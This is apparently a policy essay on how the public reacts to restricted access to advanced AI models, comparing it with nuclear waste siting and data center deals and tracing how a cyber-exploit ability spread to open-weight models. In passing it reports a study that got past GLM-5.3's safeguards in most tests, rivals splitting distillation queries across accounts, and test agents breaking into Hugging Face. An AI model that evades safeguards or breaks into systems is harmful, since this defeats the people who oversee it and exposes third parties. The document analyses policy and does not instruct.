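The cold medicine rules are the most familiar of these restrictions to most people, and Anthropic's lowest tier of vetted access similarly requires a photo ID. But the limits on pseudoephedrine are based on quantity. A sick person needs a few dozen tablets and a drug producer needs hundreds or thousands, so a cap can stop the producer with little trouble for the patient. Quantity is a less reliable way to tell good users of AI from bad ones. A security researcher might run a model for weeks to check a hospital's software, while a criminal might need a single working exploit. Caps on use would do more against a rival trying to copy a model by distillation, but the rival could split its questions among hundreds of accounts, each within its limit, as smurfs split their pseudoephedrine purchases among pharmacies.

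## Whether payment and a fair procedure reduce opposition

Cambridge residents accepted gene splicing after they had a say in the rules and before they had gained anything from it. Researchers have tested whether payment and a fair procedure reduce opposition to projects that few people want nearby, such as nuclear waste sites and power lines.

### The Swiss experiment

In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 people in central Switzerland, where the authorities were considering underground sites for radioactive waste. Interviewers asked respondents whether they would accept a site in their own community, and 50.8 percent said yes. When the interviewers repeated the question and added that parliament would pay every resident of the host community a yearly sum, acceptance fell to 24.6 percent.

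The offers reached $8,700 per person, but the amount made no difference, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post about the study. In a second survey of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0 to 27.4 percent.

In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argued that payment had crowded out civic duty. Many residents thought the waste had to go somewhere and that their community should do its part. Once money was offered, agreeing looked like a sale, and the price was too low for what they would be selling. The economists also considered whether people took the payment as a sign of danger or were holding out for more, but few respondents gave either reason.

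Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, set out the theory as an equation. A resident chooses a level of support, s, to maximize

u(s) = p(s)(b − e + r) + m(s, r) − c(s)

Here p is the chance that the project goes ahead, b the resident's benefit from it, e the harm, r the payment, m the satisfaction of doing one's duty and c the effort of supporting the project. A small increase in payment then raises support only if

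p′(s) + ∂²m/∂s∂r > 0

The first term is always positive, because more support makes the project more likely to go ahead and the payment more likely to be made. The second is negative if payment reduces the satisfaction people get from helping. Support falls when the second effect outweighs the first. Because the equation allows support to rise or fall, it explains the Swiss finding but does not predict when it will happen again.

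The interviewers asked the same people twice within minutes, which weakens the experiment. Someone who had just agreed without payment may not have wanted to look as though they could be bought.

### What the voters did

The villagers later voted on a real offer. In 1994 the waste agency, the canton of Nidwalden and the village of Wolfenschiessen signed a deal worth 3.5 million Swiss francs a year to the village for forty years, according to Année politique suisse's *Autorisation d'un dépôt pour déchets faiblement et moyennement radioactifs*. That was roughly 1,750 francs a year for each of the village's 2,000 or so residents. The canton's power company would get free electricity worth about the same amount in total.

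Sixty-three percent of the village's voters agreed to host the company that would build and run the site. But the canton had to grant a mining concession, and in June 1995, 52.5 percent of its voters refused (*Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg*). In 2002, 57.5 percent voted against a smaller test project, although the village was still in favor (Nuclear Engineering International). By 2011, 80 percent of the canton's voters opposed a repository (Ballotpedia, *Nidwalden, Switzerland, Nuclear Waste Repository Question (2011)*). After the 1995 and 2002 referendums, the federal government removed the cantons' veto from the law (Swissinfo, *Will nuclear waste ever be as welcome in Switzerland*).

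The village vote shows that a majority can vote yes when a real payment is offered. It doesn't refute the experiment, because the money was for the municipality rather than individuals, and support might have been even higher without it. The people who would have gained most voted yes, but a larger group with less to gain outvoted them.

### Later tests of payment

Simora and colleagues improved on the Swiss design by randomly assigning about 6,600 German households to different offers. Everyone voted in a hypothetical referendum on a new power line in their neighborhood.

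| Offer | Voted for the line |
|---|---|
| No payment | 66.8% |
| €100 to €500 per household each year, paid to the community for nature conservation | 65.5% |
| €100 to €500 each year, paid to the household | 62.6% |

The community payment did not reliably change support. The household payment lowered support by about 4 points, compared with 26 in Switzerland, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the economists left out city residents. Among people who turned down a payment and voted no, 37 percent said they had taken the offer as a warning, and only 10 percent said it was too low. The idea that people see payment as a sign of danger therefore seems to explain the German results better than the Swiss ones.

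Germany may also be unusual. Simora and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which community payments slightly raised acceptance of energy projects in most European Union countries, with Germany as an exception.

*Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) reports a survey of 1,001 Nevada residents about a national repository for nuclear waste. Offering them $1,000, $3,000 or $5,000 a year for twenty years did not significantly reduce opposition. Opposition depended instead on the risk they saw to future generations, which depended partly on whether they trusted the Department of Energy to run the site safely.

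*Nuclear waste in my backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2022) is the main challenge to the Swiss result. In its randomized experiment, the prospect of a nearby waste site made people less willing to accept nuclear power, and payment reduced this effect. The experiment combined the payment with a local referendum, which may be why it worked, since people who can refuse an offer have less reason to see it as pressure.

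Studies of wind farms had similar findings. In Denmark, where the law required developers to offer neighbors shares in new turbines, Jørgensen, Anker and Lassen reported in 2020 that compensation did little to increase local acceptance and that some residents saw it as bribery. In 2011 Musall and Kuik compared two towns in eastern Germany and found that residents were more favorable to wind power in the town that partly owned its turbines. Ownership gives residents a say as well as money, but a town that chooses to buy turbines probably already favored them.

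### Yucca Mountain, Carlsbad and Eurajoki

Congress passed a law to find a nuclear waste site through a fair and scientific procedure, as Western Confluence's *Principles for siting a nuclear waste repository* explains. Then in 1987 it told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain, Nevada. Nevada's governor vetoed the site in 2002, and Congress overrode the veto. The state kept fighting, and the Obama administration stopped the project after the government had spent billions of dollars. Officials in Nye County, where the mountain is, had supported the project. According to Pacific Standard's *Who Wants the Nuclear Waste?*, a federal commission later warned against forcing a site through "over the objections of a state or community."

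In the 1970s, as the potash mines in Carlsbad, New Mexico, were declining, local leaders invited the federal government to consider the nearby salt beds as a site for waste from making nuclear weapons. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant opened there in 1999. New Mexico won the power to regulate some of the waste, and an independent group of scientists checked the federal government's work.

The political scientist Hank Jenkins-Smith said Carlsbad supported the nuclear waste plant partly because it had a stake beyond money or jobs, since waste came from Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory in the same state (Newswise's *Debate Over Storage Locations for Nuclear Waste May Be Advanced*). Liberals around Albuquerque and Santa Fe opposed the plant. Public acceptance rose sharply once shipments began, according to GPS Daily's *Advancing the Debate Over Nuclear Waste Storage Locations*, so experience of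 the site may have persuaded some people whom payment and procedure had not.

Finnish law gave a municipality an absolute veto over hosting a nuclear facility. Eurajoki already had two reactors and received tax revenue from them. In 1994 its council dropped its opposition to storing spent fuel there permanently, and in January 2000 it voted 20 to 7 to accept a repository. The waste company, Posiva, had also agreed to rent a local mansion and help finance a home for elderly people.

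Carlsbad and Eurajoki could refuse but agreed, while the state that couldn't refuse fought for decades. But both communities also knew mining or nuclear power well and needed the income, so these three cases can't separate the effect of a veto from the effects of money and familiarity. A fourth place, Nidwalden, also had a veto and used it to refuse.

### What a fair procedure adds

The psychologist Tom Tyler found in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that Chicago residents judged the police and courts largely by whether the procedure was fair, and less by whether they got what they wanted. He interviewed 1,575 people and questioned 804 of them again a year later. Interviews like these can't rule out that people who already trust the police remember their treatment as fair.

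In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, some students gave their views before the experimenter set their work target, and others only after the target was final. Both groups thought the procedure fairer than students who had no say did, and those who spoke before the target was set thought it fairest. Even an empty consultation can therefore make a decision feel fairer, which is awkward for people who want officials to consult the public honestly.

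The effect is less dependable outside the laboratory. Police in Queensland, Australia, conducted randomly chosen roadside breath tests with a script that explained the test and invited drivers' opinions. Drivers who heard it thought better of the police. When researchers repeated the experiment in Scotland, drivers in the scripted group trusted the police no more than other drivers did and were somewhat less satisfied.

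Swiss residents had similar priorities about nuclear waste. *Panik, Protest und Paralyse* (Oberholzer-Gee, Frey and colleagues, 1995) found that people who might have to live near a site cared most about the fairness of the procedure. They disliked auctions, and a large majority wanted the affected community to have authority over the decision. *Fair siting procedures* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1996) found that residents were more willing to host a site if they thought the rules for choosing it were acceptable, which mostly meant fair.

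*Incentives and Siting Process for RW facilities* describes a 1980 survey in rural Wisconsin, which suggested that incentives may raise support for a nuclear waste site. But the analysis treats guaranteed safety, some local control and legitimate negotiations as possible preconditions.

### Data center agreements

Companies that build data centers increasingly sign community benefits agreements, contracts that promise money or limits on noise and water use. The developer usually gets more support or less opposition in return, according to Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026) compares ten agreements, five of which appear below.

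| Place | Promised to the community | Given to the developer | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million; at most 20,000 gallons of water a day | No tax break in the agreement | A letter of credit secures the money; the city can complain about noise once every two years |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million | Tax rebates of about $529 million | The city can suspend or end the deal |
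| Festus, Missouri | $40 million over ten years | Tax on equipment waived in full for five years, then in part for twenty | Talks and mediation, then court |
| St. Louis, Missouri | Almost $16 million | No tax break | Payments if jobs or tax revenue fall short |
| Frederick County, Maryland | More than $110 million | Zoning frozen during construction | Damages, after arbitration that isn't binding |

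Community payments look more generous when the tax breaks that come with them aren't mentioned. Cedar Rapids is giving back about 29 times as much in tax as it will receive for its community fund, although it expects to keep hundreds of millions of dollars in other property tax.

There is little evidence yet on whether companies keep these promises, because most of the agreements are too new. Officials whom the Federation of American Scientists interviewed knew of no data center that had closed, so nobody has tested the clauses on cleaning up after a closure. The water utilities and environmental groups it interviewed complained that they couldn't check actual water and power use against what developers had promised. In Lancaster the city enforces the agreement, and the World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* points out that local politics may limit how hard it tries.

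Nobody seems to have measured opposition in a town before and after it signed an agreement. Nationally, opposition to local data centers rose 12 points to 61 percent between early 2026 and the summer, while views of AI hardly changed (Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*). Agreements were still rare, so this doesn't show that they failed to reduce opposition.

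The procedure often looks unfair too. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* (2026), developers and officials often negotiate in private under non-disclosure agreements, and the public has fewer chances to comment than it would on an ordinance. In Frederick County, opponents wanted a referendum on land the council had set aside for data centers, but Maryland's highest court blocked it.

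In surveys, many people say they are open to data centers in exchange for financial benefits. Seventy-four percent of respondents to a Yale survey, reported by the Nevada radio station KNPR (2026), said they would be more supportive if developers helped offset their electricity costs. In a poll cited by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, support for local data centers rose from 31 to 59 percent when the question included a 10 percent cut in property taxes. The group objected that the pollster seemed to have made up the 10 percent figure. Few towns could expect so large a cut.

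Researchers at the University of Virginia asked people who didn't support a local data center what payment would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22 percent wanted more than $1 million (National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project*). Lancaster's $20 million comes to about $345 for each of its roughly 58,000 residents.

The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reports a randomized experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. People judged the other facilities on their own merits but seemed to judge a data center as part of the AI industry. If so, a local benefit such as a new fire station would address only part of the objection. Who runs the data center may also matter. In a German experiment, people strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and the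 preference was large even compared with the effect of higher electricity prices (*How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*).

### From accepting a site to accepting exclusion

A waste site burdens a few people for everyone's benefit, whereas an access control excludes almost everyone from a model that a few organizations can use. No municipality like Eurajoki could accept or refuse the control on the public's behalf.

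The closest parallel to access controls is the canton of Nidwalden. Giving Mythos to more hospitals and security firms should win over the recipients, like paying Wolfenschiessen. But people who get nothing can outvote them, as they did twice in Nidwalden. On the bargaining view, the benefits therefore have to reach well beyond approved users, for example through safer hospitals.

Crowding out could still happen. Some people presumably accept that they can't use Mythos because they think it would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and offering them access as a reward would undermine that belief. Payment also changed some Germans' view of the danger, but by making the power line seem riskier. A cash dividend wouldn't suggest that Mythos is either safer or riskier than people thought.

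The evidence on fair procedure is most relevant to people who apply for a vetted tier. A hospital director who gets a refusal letter with reasons is in much the same position as the Chicago residents Tyler studied, who had dealt with an official and could judge how it went. Most people will never apply, so a fair procedure would influence them mainly by preventing scandals that would damage the system's reputation.

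### A trial with real access

Survey questions about hypothetical access would be a poor test, since the Swiss answered one way in a questionnaire and voted another way. A better test would give out something real by lottery. The federal government could do this if it expands its hospital security pilot, because it can't reach every hospital at once.

Suppose 150 rural counties with a hospital apply. A lottery puts them in three groups of 50:

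- hospitals that get a yearly security test with a restricted model, and repairs;
- hospitals that get ordinary security help of the same value;
- hospitals that wait a year.

In half of each group, chosen at random, officials would publish the criteria, hold a hearing and explain the result. In the other half they would announce only the result. Researchers would question 60 residents per county, or 9,000 people per round, before the lottery and again a year later. They would ask whether companies should be allowed to give only vetted users access to a model that is very good at hacking. If answers from the same county are only slightly more alike than answers from different counties, the trial could detect a difference of about 5 points between two groups.

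The bargaining view predicts more support for vetting in the first group than in the second. If support is equal in the two groups, residents may be grateful for the help, but the restricted model did not increase their support. The fair-selection view predicts more support wherever officials explained their decisions, including in the counties that have to wait. Lower support in the first group than in the third would suggest crowding out.

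The researchers should also ask residents whether they had heard of the program. Most probably won't have, and the trial would then mainly show that an unnoticed benefit doesn't increase support. The researchers should therefore survey hospital staff separately, since staff will know what they received. A developer could run a smaller trial sooner, whenever more qualified people apply for a vetted tier than it can admit. It could choose among them by lottery, then ask both those admitted and those turned away the same question six months later.

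## How long people are excluded and what they can use instead

An applicant who loses a lottery for access to a restricted model may not mind much if everyone gets it two weeks later, or if a model already on sale is nearly as good. So resentment probably depends on how long people are excluded, how much they lose and what they can use in the meantime. The restrictions since April differ a good deal on all three.

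| Restriction | How long it lasted | What the public lacked | What people could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview withheld | Nine weeks, until Fable 5 came out | The whole model | GPT-5.5, from April 23 |
| Fable 5 shut down | Nineteen days | A model they had just started using | Opus 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 limited to partners | About two weeks | The whole model | GPT-5.5, and Fable 5 from July 1 |
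| Fable 5's restricted topics | No end date | Its answers in a few fields | Opus 4.8, for the same request |

Mythos Preview was ahead for less than the nine weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In British government tests, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 percent of expert-level cybersecurity tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so ordinary customers could not use all of that skill.

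### What an ordinary user loses

Most people would not notice any loss from a two-week delay. Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters keeps using the old model, and a programmer works for two more weeks with their existing tools.

The Fable 5 shutdown was about as short but did more damage. At the launch, Anthropic's head of product management told Nolan that customers should give the model their most challenging work, including projects that might run overnight. Customers who followed that advice on Tuesday lost access to the model on Friday.

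The restrictions barely affect the average user but seriously limit a few. The restricted topics include cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation and building advanced AI. Opus 4.8, which usually answers in Fable 5's place, was a decent substitute in June. *Behold Mythos!* reports that it ranked second on a broad index of ability, four points behind Fable 5.

Switches fall unevenly across users. Anthropic puts the share of sessions without a switch at 95 percent or more, so if switches were spread evenly, someone with one session each working day would see one about once a month at most. But a retired bus driver may never see one, while a chemistry teacher or a security tester could see several a day, with no end date. Users like the teacher and the tester are the most likely to stay angry, and Anthropic built its vetted tiers for them.

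### When short delays add up

A series of short delays can become a lasting gap. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects each new model to go first to US security agencies, then to trusted defenders, then to firms that pass strict identity checks. Everyone else would get it a few months after development, often through limited products, and by then the next model would be going through the same stages.

The effect of a delay depends on how long it is compared with the time between models. If a developer finishes a new model every three months and the public waits two weeks for each one, the public is behind about 15 percent of the time. If the wait is three months, the public is always one model behind, even though the developer releases every model as promised. Delays in 2026 have mostly been closer to two weeks, so most users have not experienced this constant lag, but it remains a risk.

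### Three causes of scarcity

Leicht gives three reasons to expect the best AI to be scarce. The most familiar is security against criminals who would misuse a model and rivals who would copy it by distillation. Leicht thinks developers can't let rivals copy a model within six months, so they will check customers more strictly even when nobody fears an attack.

Limited computing power would keep the newest models scarce even if they were perfectly safe. A software company can sell another copy of a program at almost no cost, but every answer from an AI model uses chips that could have served somebody else. Anthropic was so short of chips that it looked for spare capacity at a data center owned by its rival xAI. When chips are short, a developer gains little from admitting another small customer, and it first serves buyers who can pay more or who earn more from each answer.

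The third cause is the US government's involvement, and officials may have aims besides safety. The NSA might want to exploit flaws a model finds before anyone fixes them, and the White House, which already links unrelated disputes in trade talks, might withhold models to win concessions. Leicht presents both as predictions, not as things officials have done.

The causes reinforce each other, so it is hard to know why any particular model is unavailable. A developer without enough chips to serve the public has less reason to hurry its safety work, and it looks better if it says a model is too dangerous to release than too expensive to run. In April, some people suspected that Mythos Preview was being held back because of cost rather than danger, and outsiders still can't tell whether they were right.

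### Price and safety rules

Price probably keeps more people from the best models than safety rules do. Fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered a switch, while about 94% of OpenAI's weekly users don't pay for a subscription. The gap is very large, though the figures come from different companies, one counts sessions and the other counts users, and many people who don't pay have no wish to.

Cost affects heavy users most because developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. The small dental software company in the hypothetical county might have a model check its code, reading 20 million tokens and writing 1 million. At list prices, without discounts for repeated text, that costs $250 with Fable 5 and $125 with Opus 4.8. With GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it costs about $32 at the prices given in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company may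 decide it can afford the check only once a year, even though no official has excluded it from anything.

People who use these products can tell whether price or a safety restriction is excluding them, because they see either a price list or a message that their request was blocked. People who only read headlines about a model for big companies probably can't. The users who complained of a "permanent underclass" in June treated subscription prices and Project Glasswing as one grievance. No national poll seems to have included a question about why people think they lack the best models.

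Confusing high prices with safety restrictions matters because the remedies differ. Cheaper computing would not help a security tester who keeps getting refusals, and scrapping the safety rules would not lower the price of Fable 5.

### How quickly a given ability gets cheaper

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could answer three-quarters of the questions on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

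Prices fall fastest for the newest abilities. 爱范儿's *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of the same Epoch AI research, reports that the cost of matching a new best score falls about 75-fold over a year, and that the decline slows after about two years. The cost of useful work may fall more slowly, because test scores don't measure it directly and developers may have trained some models with these tests in mind. But even if the real rate were half of Epoch's 13-fold estimate, a job that costs $100 today would cost about $15 next year.

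Falling prices should ease complaints about price within a year or two, but only for people who want today's level of ability. Leicht points out that cheap access to last year's best model does not make this year's best model any cheaper. In Runciman's terms, falling prices help people who compare themselves with their own past, but do little for the dental software company if its larger competitor always has the newer model.

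In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Tabarrok (2026) drew another conclusion from Epoch's figures: open-weight models threaten the leading companies less than people think, because closed models are also getting cheaper at every level of ability. That is true for most customers, but a cheaper closed model can have the same safety classifiers, so people who object to them will still look for an open one.

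### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models have usually been three to ten months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test. Epoch AI estimates that the gap in overall ability has averaged four months since January 2026, compared with about three months in its October 2025 estimate, so the gap has not been closing steadily.

Differences between the tests explain part of the range. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so I would treat the longer figure as closer to the truth for unfamiliar work.

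In July, Britain's AI Security Institute published its first estimate of the gap in cybersecurity, the ability behind most of the restrictions. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The institute warned that this did not show whether open models would match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By the fall, they had not fully done so. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, scored at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

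An open-weight model is therefore a real alternative only to a restriction that lasts about half a year or more.

### One ability, from April to October

Mythos Preview became famous for its ability to build a working exploit with little human help. The table tracks the spread of this ability until anyone with enough computing power could have some version of it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use the ability |
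|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview | About 50 organizations |
| June 9 | Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public but sent cybersecurity requests to a weaker model | Vetted users |
| July | The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which could do only part of the job | Vetted users |
| August 14 | Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 and held back its parameters | Z.ai's customers, within its safeguards |
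| September | GLM-5.3's parameters were public | Anyone who could run the model |
| October 29 | Epoch AI published the cost of using it on a real browser | Anyone who could run the model |

The progress was uneven, as Kimi K3's results show. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British institute and its American counterpart, reports that the model never gained full control of the target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. But Kimi K3 completed a simulated break-in to a company network once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, and GPT-5.5 the second.

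Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would also delay its release, holding back the parameters for two weeks to strengthen its controls. The public waited about as long for GPT-5.6. Unlike OpenAI, Z.ai could not withdraw access to its model once it had published the parameters.

By late September, researchers at Anthropic thought models like Mythos Preview had "now arrived." In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in at least 64 percent of simulated tests. A month later, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

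Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and "arrived" slightly overstates the case. Barry's estimate would put GLM-5.3 level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview, and in Z.ai's own tests it scored 54 percent on exploit writing, against 78 percent for Mythos 5. Working from a published fix is also easier than finding an unknown flaw. Still, an ability that Anthropic thought too dangerous to sell in April was partly available to the public within six months, at a price a criminal gang could afford.

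### What substitutes do to the safety case

People shut out of a restricted model have less to object to when they can use another model instead. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July, and Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself. A small security team in the same position no longer has to wait to be approved for a restricted model.

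But substitutes also make the list harder to defend. If criminals can download an ability, withholding it from a dental software company no longer protects anyone from those criminals, and the approved firms benefit most. Z.ai used this argument to sell GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen of Reuters wrote that the company wanted advanced tools to reach open-source developers and smaller security teams, and presented the launch as a challenge to the restricted release of Mythos. Doubts had begun earlier, when Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos.

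The best reply is that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. On that view, a rival's arrival in September doesn't show that the restriction failed, but the restriction should loosen once the head start is over. A developer that kept the same access list for another year would appear to be protecting its customers' advantage.

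Anthropic loosened its access restriction a week after Fasano and colleagues published their analysis, opening Mythos models to individual applicants. The company had planned to widen access anyway, so the timing may be a coincidence, but it was the right moment politically.

This reasoning applies only to abilities that open models have matched. UK AISI tested cyber abilities and warned against drawing conclusions about others. If no downloadable model can match a restricted one in biology, the safety case for that restriction still holds.

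The alternative is to restrict the substitutes too. Anthropic's chief executive has written that open models may pose a higher risk but that all powerful models should face safety tests, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). But restricting American open-weight models would do little about Chinese ones and would take away tools that many programmers already use.

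### AI that nobody can switch off

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who once led Google's Brain research team, argued in June that the restrictions would create demand for such substitutes. Within two weeks, Anthropic had limited what Fable 5 would do for other AI developers, and the Commerce Department had forced it offline. Ng thought businesses and governments would remember both events and would now try to get AI that no outsider could shut off.

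Ng mainly cited what countries had done in similar positions. China's chip industry had advanced slowly for decades, then sped up after Washington restricted its supply, and American efforts to produce rare earth minerals accelerated after China threatened to withhold them. Ng accepted that training a frontier model is hard and that the new efforts might not succeed.

An open-weight model also lets a business keep its data to itself by running the model on its own machines, whereas Anthropic keeps business customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to look for misuse. But few companies own machines that can run GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters. Most would rent servers from a cloud provider, which a government can also order to stop. Only smaller models are fully out of a government's reach, and in August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer hardware were up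 to a year behind the frontier.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that dissatisfied customers can either leave or complain, and that when leaving is easy, those who care most about quality often go first. Open-weight models make leaving easier for the programmers and security researchers who were angriest in June. If they left, a protest movement against access controls would lose some of its most capable members, and the developers could no longer see what those people do with a powerful model.
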